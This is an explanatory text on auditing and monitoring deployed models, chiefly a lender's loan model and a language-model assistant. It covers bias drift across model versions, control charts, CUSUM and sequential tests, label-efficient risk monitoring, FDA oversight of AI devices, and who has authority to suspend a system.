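If the gap between groups stays above 5 points, the chief executive can restrict the model, withdraw it or accept the gap. Accepting it requires a written reason and an end date, and the entry stays open until that date.

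## Deciding when to audit again

The results of an audit go out of date at different speeds. The finding that the loan model's training table contained the reminder count will hold for as long as the lender uses that model, but the calibration figures hold only until the borrowers change. Results may also go out of date because reviewers who have seen hundreds of false alarms start approving flagged applications without checking them carefully, or because an attacker finds a trick that nobody knew at the time of the audit.

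The lender at least decides when its own model changes, but a supplier owns the language model behind its assistant and can change it at any time.

### The same audit, three times in 13 months

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the best evidence on how quickly such changes affect an audit. In the study, language models from five providers read a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied within each comparison; the pitch stayed the same. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. Combining them with two levels of university prestige in three countries produced 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times.

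Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. A third round in October 2026 used six models and six pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. The table shows how much more the models invested in founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than in founders from less prestigious universities in the same countries. The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the average investments divided by their standard deviation.

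| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 throughout | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0, 3.7, then 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek: V3.1, then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral: Large 2411, then 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Every model favoured the elite universities in every round, but the size of the preference varied widely. GPT-4.1 was the only model still available under its 2025 name a year later, and its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects tested together). For example, it had favoured founders with French names over those with White American names by 0.30, but this preference was gone a year later.

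The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker for any single effect. Once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and corrected for testing nine effects, none of the individual changes was significant. The 2025 responses also aren't labelled with the model that produced them. The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the difference. But each model had only one repeat run, after five weeks, which is too few to show how much results normally vary. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose by 0.17 in those five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's fell in a year, and Facchini can't say whether that was a real change or noise.

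When a provider replaces a model, the bias can also move to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's old model gave the founders it funded from elite universities about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded, and its successor gave them only €9,000 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the test of funding amounts would have reported an improvement.

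Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents of the five providers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. Stated notice periods for withdrawing a generally available model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the provider gave three months' notice instead of six. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 and announced this only in a changelog. If someone had audited the older model on 14 September, requests for it would have started going to a different model 24 days later. New York, by comparison, accepts a bias audit for a year.

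### Auditing a class of models

Facchini proposes auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because a bias they share will outlast any one of them. The preference for elite universities fits this idea because it appeared in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October it was also statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

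But Facchini deliberately chose a bias that was likely to be large and common to all the models. The preference for French names lasted less than a year in one model. A class audit also can't show whether the current model meets a numerical criterion. Suppose a fund had tolerated an average gap of €40,000 between founders from elite and other universities. All four models from 2025 would have passed, but DeepSeek's successor, with a gap of €75,000, would have failed.

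A class audit is therefore a good way to decide what to test, but the lender still has to test each new model. If earlier versions of its assistant gave less helpful answers to people with certain names, the auditor should check the next version for that first. Using the same prompts and scoring rules for every version makes the results comparable.

### A monitoring plan for the loan model

Between audits, the lender needs measurements that can show when the old evidence no longer applies:

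| When | What the lender records or measures |
|---|---|
| Every application | Inputs as the model received them, model and pipeline versions, score, decision and any change a reviewer made; for the assistant, the prompt and the model name the supplier returned |
| Every week | Missing or impossible values, share of applications flagged, and whether made-up applications reach the review queue |
| Every month | Mix of borrowers, share flagged in each group, payments 60 days late among loans of the same age, and known attacks on the assistant |
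| When a month's loans are twelve months old | The four counts for each group, calibration and the error rate |

The monthly comparison should use the same reference data each time, normally the data from the last full audit. Suppose the share of self-employed borrowers rose by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 50%. If the lender compared each month only with the one before, the population stability index would never reach 0.001, even though comparing the last month with the first would give 0.42.

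Reviewers need monitoring as well. The lender can add a few applications with known errors to their queue each month and count how many they catch.

### Why weekly tests need their own statistics

If nothing has changed, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of giving at least one false alarm. Testing all the data collected so far each week doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor who keeps repeating an ordinary 5% test on a growing dataset is certain to get a false alarm eventually. The Bonferroni correction works for a fixed number of tests, but monitoring has no planned end.

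Control charts, which factories have used for about a century, raise an alarm only when a measurement is far outside its normal range. The lender makes about 2,300 loans a week and flags about 20% of them, so chance alone gives the weekly flagged share a standard deviation of 0.83 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, here 17.5% and 22.5%. With these limits, the chance of a false alarm is 0.27% in any week, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 13%. The lender should base the limits on how much past weeks varied, because holidays and pay days also affect who applies.

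A basic control chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the share flagged rose to 21.5%, the chart would take about nine weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) is faster because it adds up the weekly differences:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 20 − 0.4)

Here *x*ₜ is the percentage flagged in week *t*, and 0.4 is an allowance of about half a standard deviation. The lender raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 4.2, or about five standard deviations. A rise to 21.5% adds about 1.1 to the sum each week, so the alarm would come after four or five weeks. If nothing changed, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 18 years. Dolin and colleagues cite a study that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs of medical AI.

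### Tests that can stop at any time

Some sequential tests limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the auditor looks at the results. Suppose the lender claims that its assistant misreads at most 5% of payslips, and staff check a random selection one at a time. The auditor starts with a score of 1, doubles it for each misread payslip and multiplies it by 0.947 for each one read correctly. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 10% misreading rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate (0.10/0.05 and 0.90/0.95).

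If the assistant misreads exactly 5% of payslips, the expected score stays at 1, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. If it misreads fewer, the expected score falls. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every payslip and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20. If the true misreading rate were 10%, the alarm would come after about 160 payslips on average.

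### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Checking payslips by hand is expensive, but a second language model can check thousands cheaply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct a large number of predicted ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

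error rate = predicted rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − predicted rate on labelled cases)

Suppose the second model flags errors in 6% of 2,000 payslips that staff haven't checked. In another 100 that staff have checked, the model flags errors in 5%, but staff found them in 8%. The estimated error rate is 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%. The method also weights the predictions by how well they have matched the true labels so far.

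The monitor averages these estimates over the whole period since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on this average exceeds the upper bound on the original error rate by more than a preset tolerance. The lower bound is valid at any stopping time. If the labelled cases are a random sample, the limit on false alarms holds even when the second model is poor, though detection is then slower.

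Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a 2022 method that uses only true labels. At each step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Task | Harm passes the tolerance | Alarm, labels only | Alarm, labels and predictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Questions to a language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

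The predictions cut the delay by 20% for the images and 12% for the questions. A stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, triggered the alarm on the questions earlier, at about step 450. A third method, which used no true labels, raised no alarm on the images during the experiment. The gains are useful but modest. These experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

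Averaging over the whole period can also hide a recent failure. Suppose the loan model had an error rate of 21.2% for two years, then jumped to 30%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the average would take eight months to pass 23.2%, even with perfect data. The payslip score has a similar weakness, because a long run of good results can push it so low that it takes a long time to rise again. The lender should therefore restart both the average and the score after each audit, and accept that each restart adds a small chance of a false alarm.

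The lender can use the method for payslips now, but for loans only with an early signal such as a late payment.

### Which changes trigger an audit

A partial audit repeats the checks that a change could affect. A full audit starts again from the scope and the claims.

| Change | What to audit |
|---|---|
| A supplier redefines a data field | Pipeline, distribution shift and calibration |
| The lender moves the threshold | The four counts, fairness and manipulation |
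| An input or score drifts past its limit | Distribution shift, then calibration and fairness |
| Fraud staff find a new trick | Manipulation |
| The assistant's supplier changes or redirects the model | All the assistant's tests |
| The lender retrains the loan model | Full audit |
| The lender uses the scores for a new purpose, such as pricing | Full audit |
| Twelve months pass without a full audit | Full audit |

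Facchini would tie repeat audits to events like these instead of fixed dates, but the customer can't see some of them. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it doesn't give dates. Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while the model name in its responses stayed the same. The lender therefore needs regular tests as well as audits triggered by events.

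### Monitoring in medicine

Dolin and colleagues argue for monitoring with explicit error rates in health care, where they say current checks are often manual, sporadic and reactive. By the time clinicians notice a decline, it may already have harmed patients. They cite a 2024 review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they didn't report.

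They distinguish between testing whether performance has declined from its original level and testing whether it meets a fixed minimum. The loan model shows why both tests are useful. If its true-positive rate fell from 44% to 41%, it would still meet the 40% minimum but would fail a test that allowed a drop of only 2 percentage points. They also warn that average performance can hide a decline in one group of patients.

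Dolin and colleagues prefer this approach to models that keep updating themselves, because constant updates make it hard to tell which version caused a failure. Their framework doesn't cover language models, and they acknowledge that the shortage of true labels remains an open problem.

The FDA still hasn't finalized its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a priority for fiscal 2027. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comments on measuring real-world performance, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

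In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions. The law firm Katten reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. Monitoring the foundation model would be difficult if its supplier gave little notice of changes.

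The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a non-profit that works on health-care safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the method and has begun to receive reports of problems with AI devices.

### Who may stop the system

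ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management separates this authority into the powers to override the system in a single case, to suspend it, and to bring it back into use.

At the lender, any reviewer should be able to override the model on an application. The head of lending and a deputy should be able to suspend the model at any hour without the developers' consent. Restarting it should require the internal audit unit to repeat the checks related to the failure.

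The lender should write down in advance which results require suspension. These might include a batch of incomes that are all one-twelfth of the correct figure, or a true-positive rate whose whole confidence interval is below 40%. For the assistant, a single reply containing another borrower's details should be enough.

The lender also needs a way to choose applications for review while the model is off. It could use an earlier version of the model without the fault, or review the 2,000 applicants with the highest debt-to-income ratios. The auditor should test this fallback on old loans, and staff should practise switching to it.
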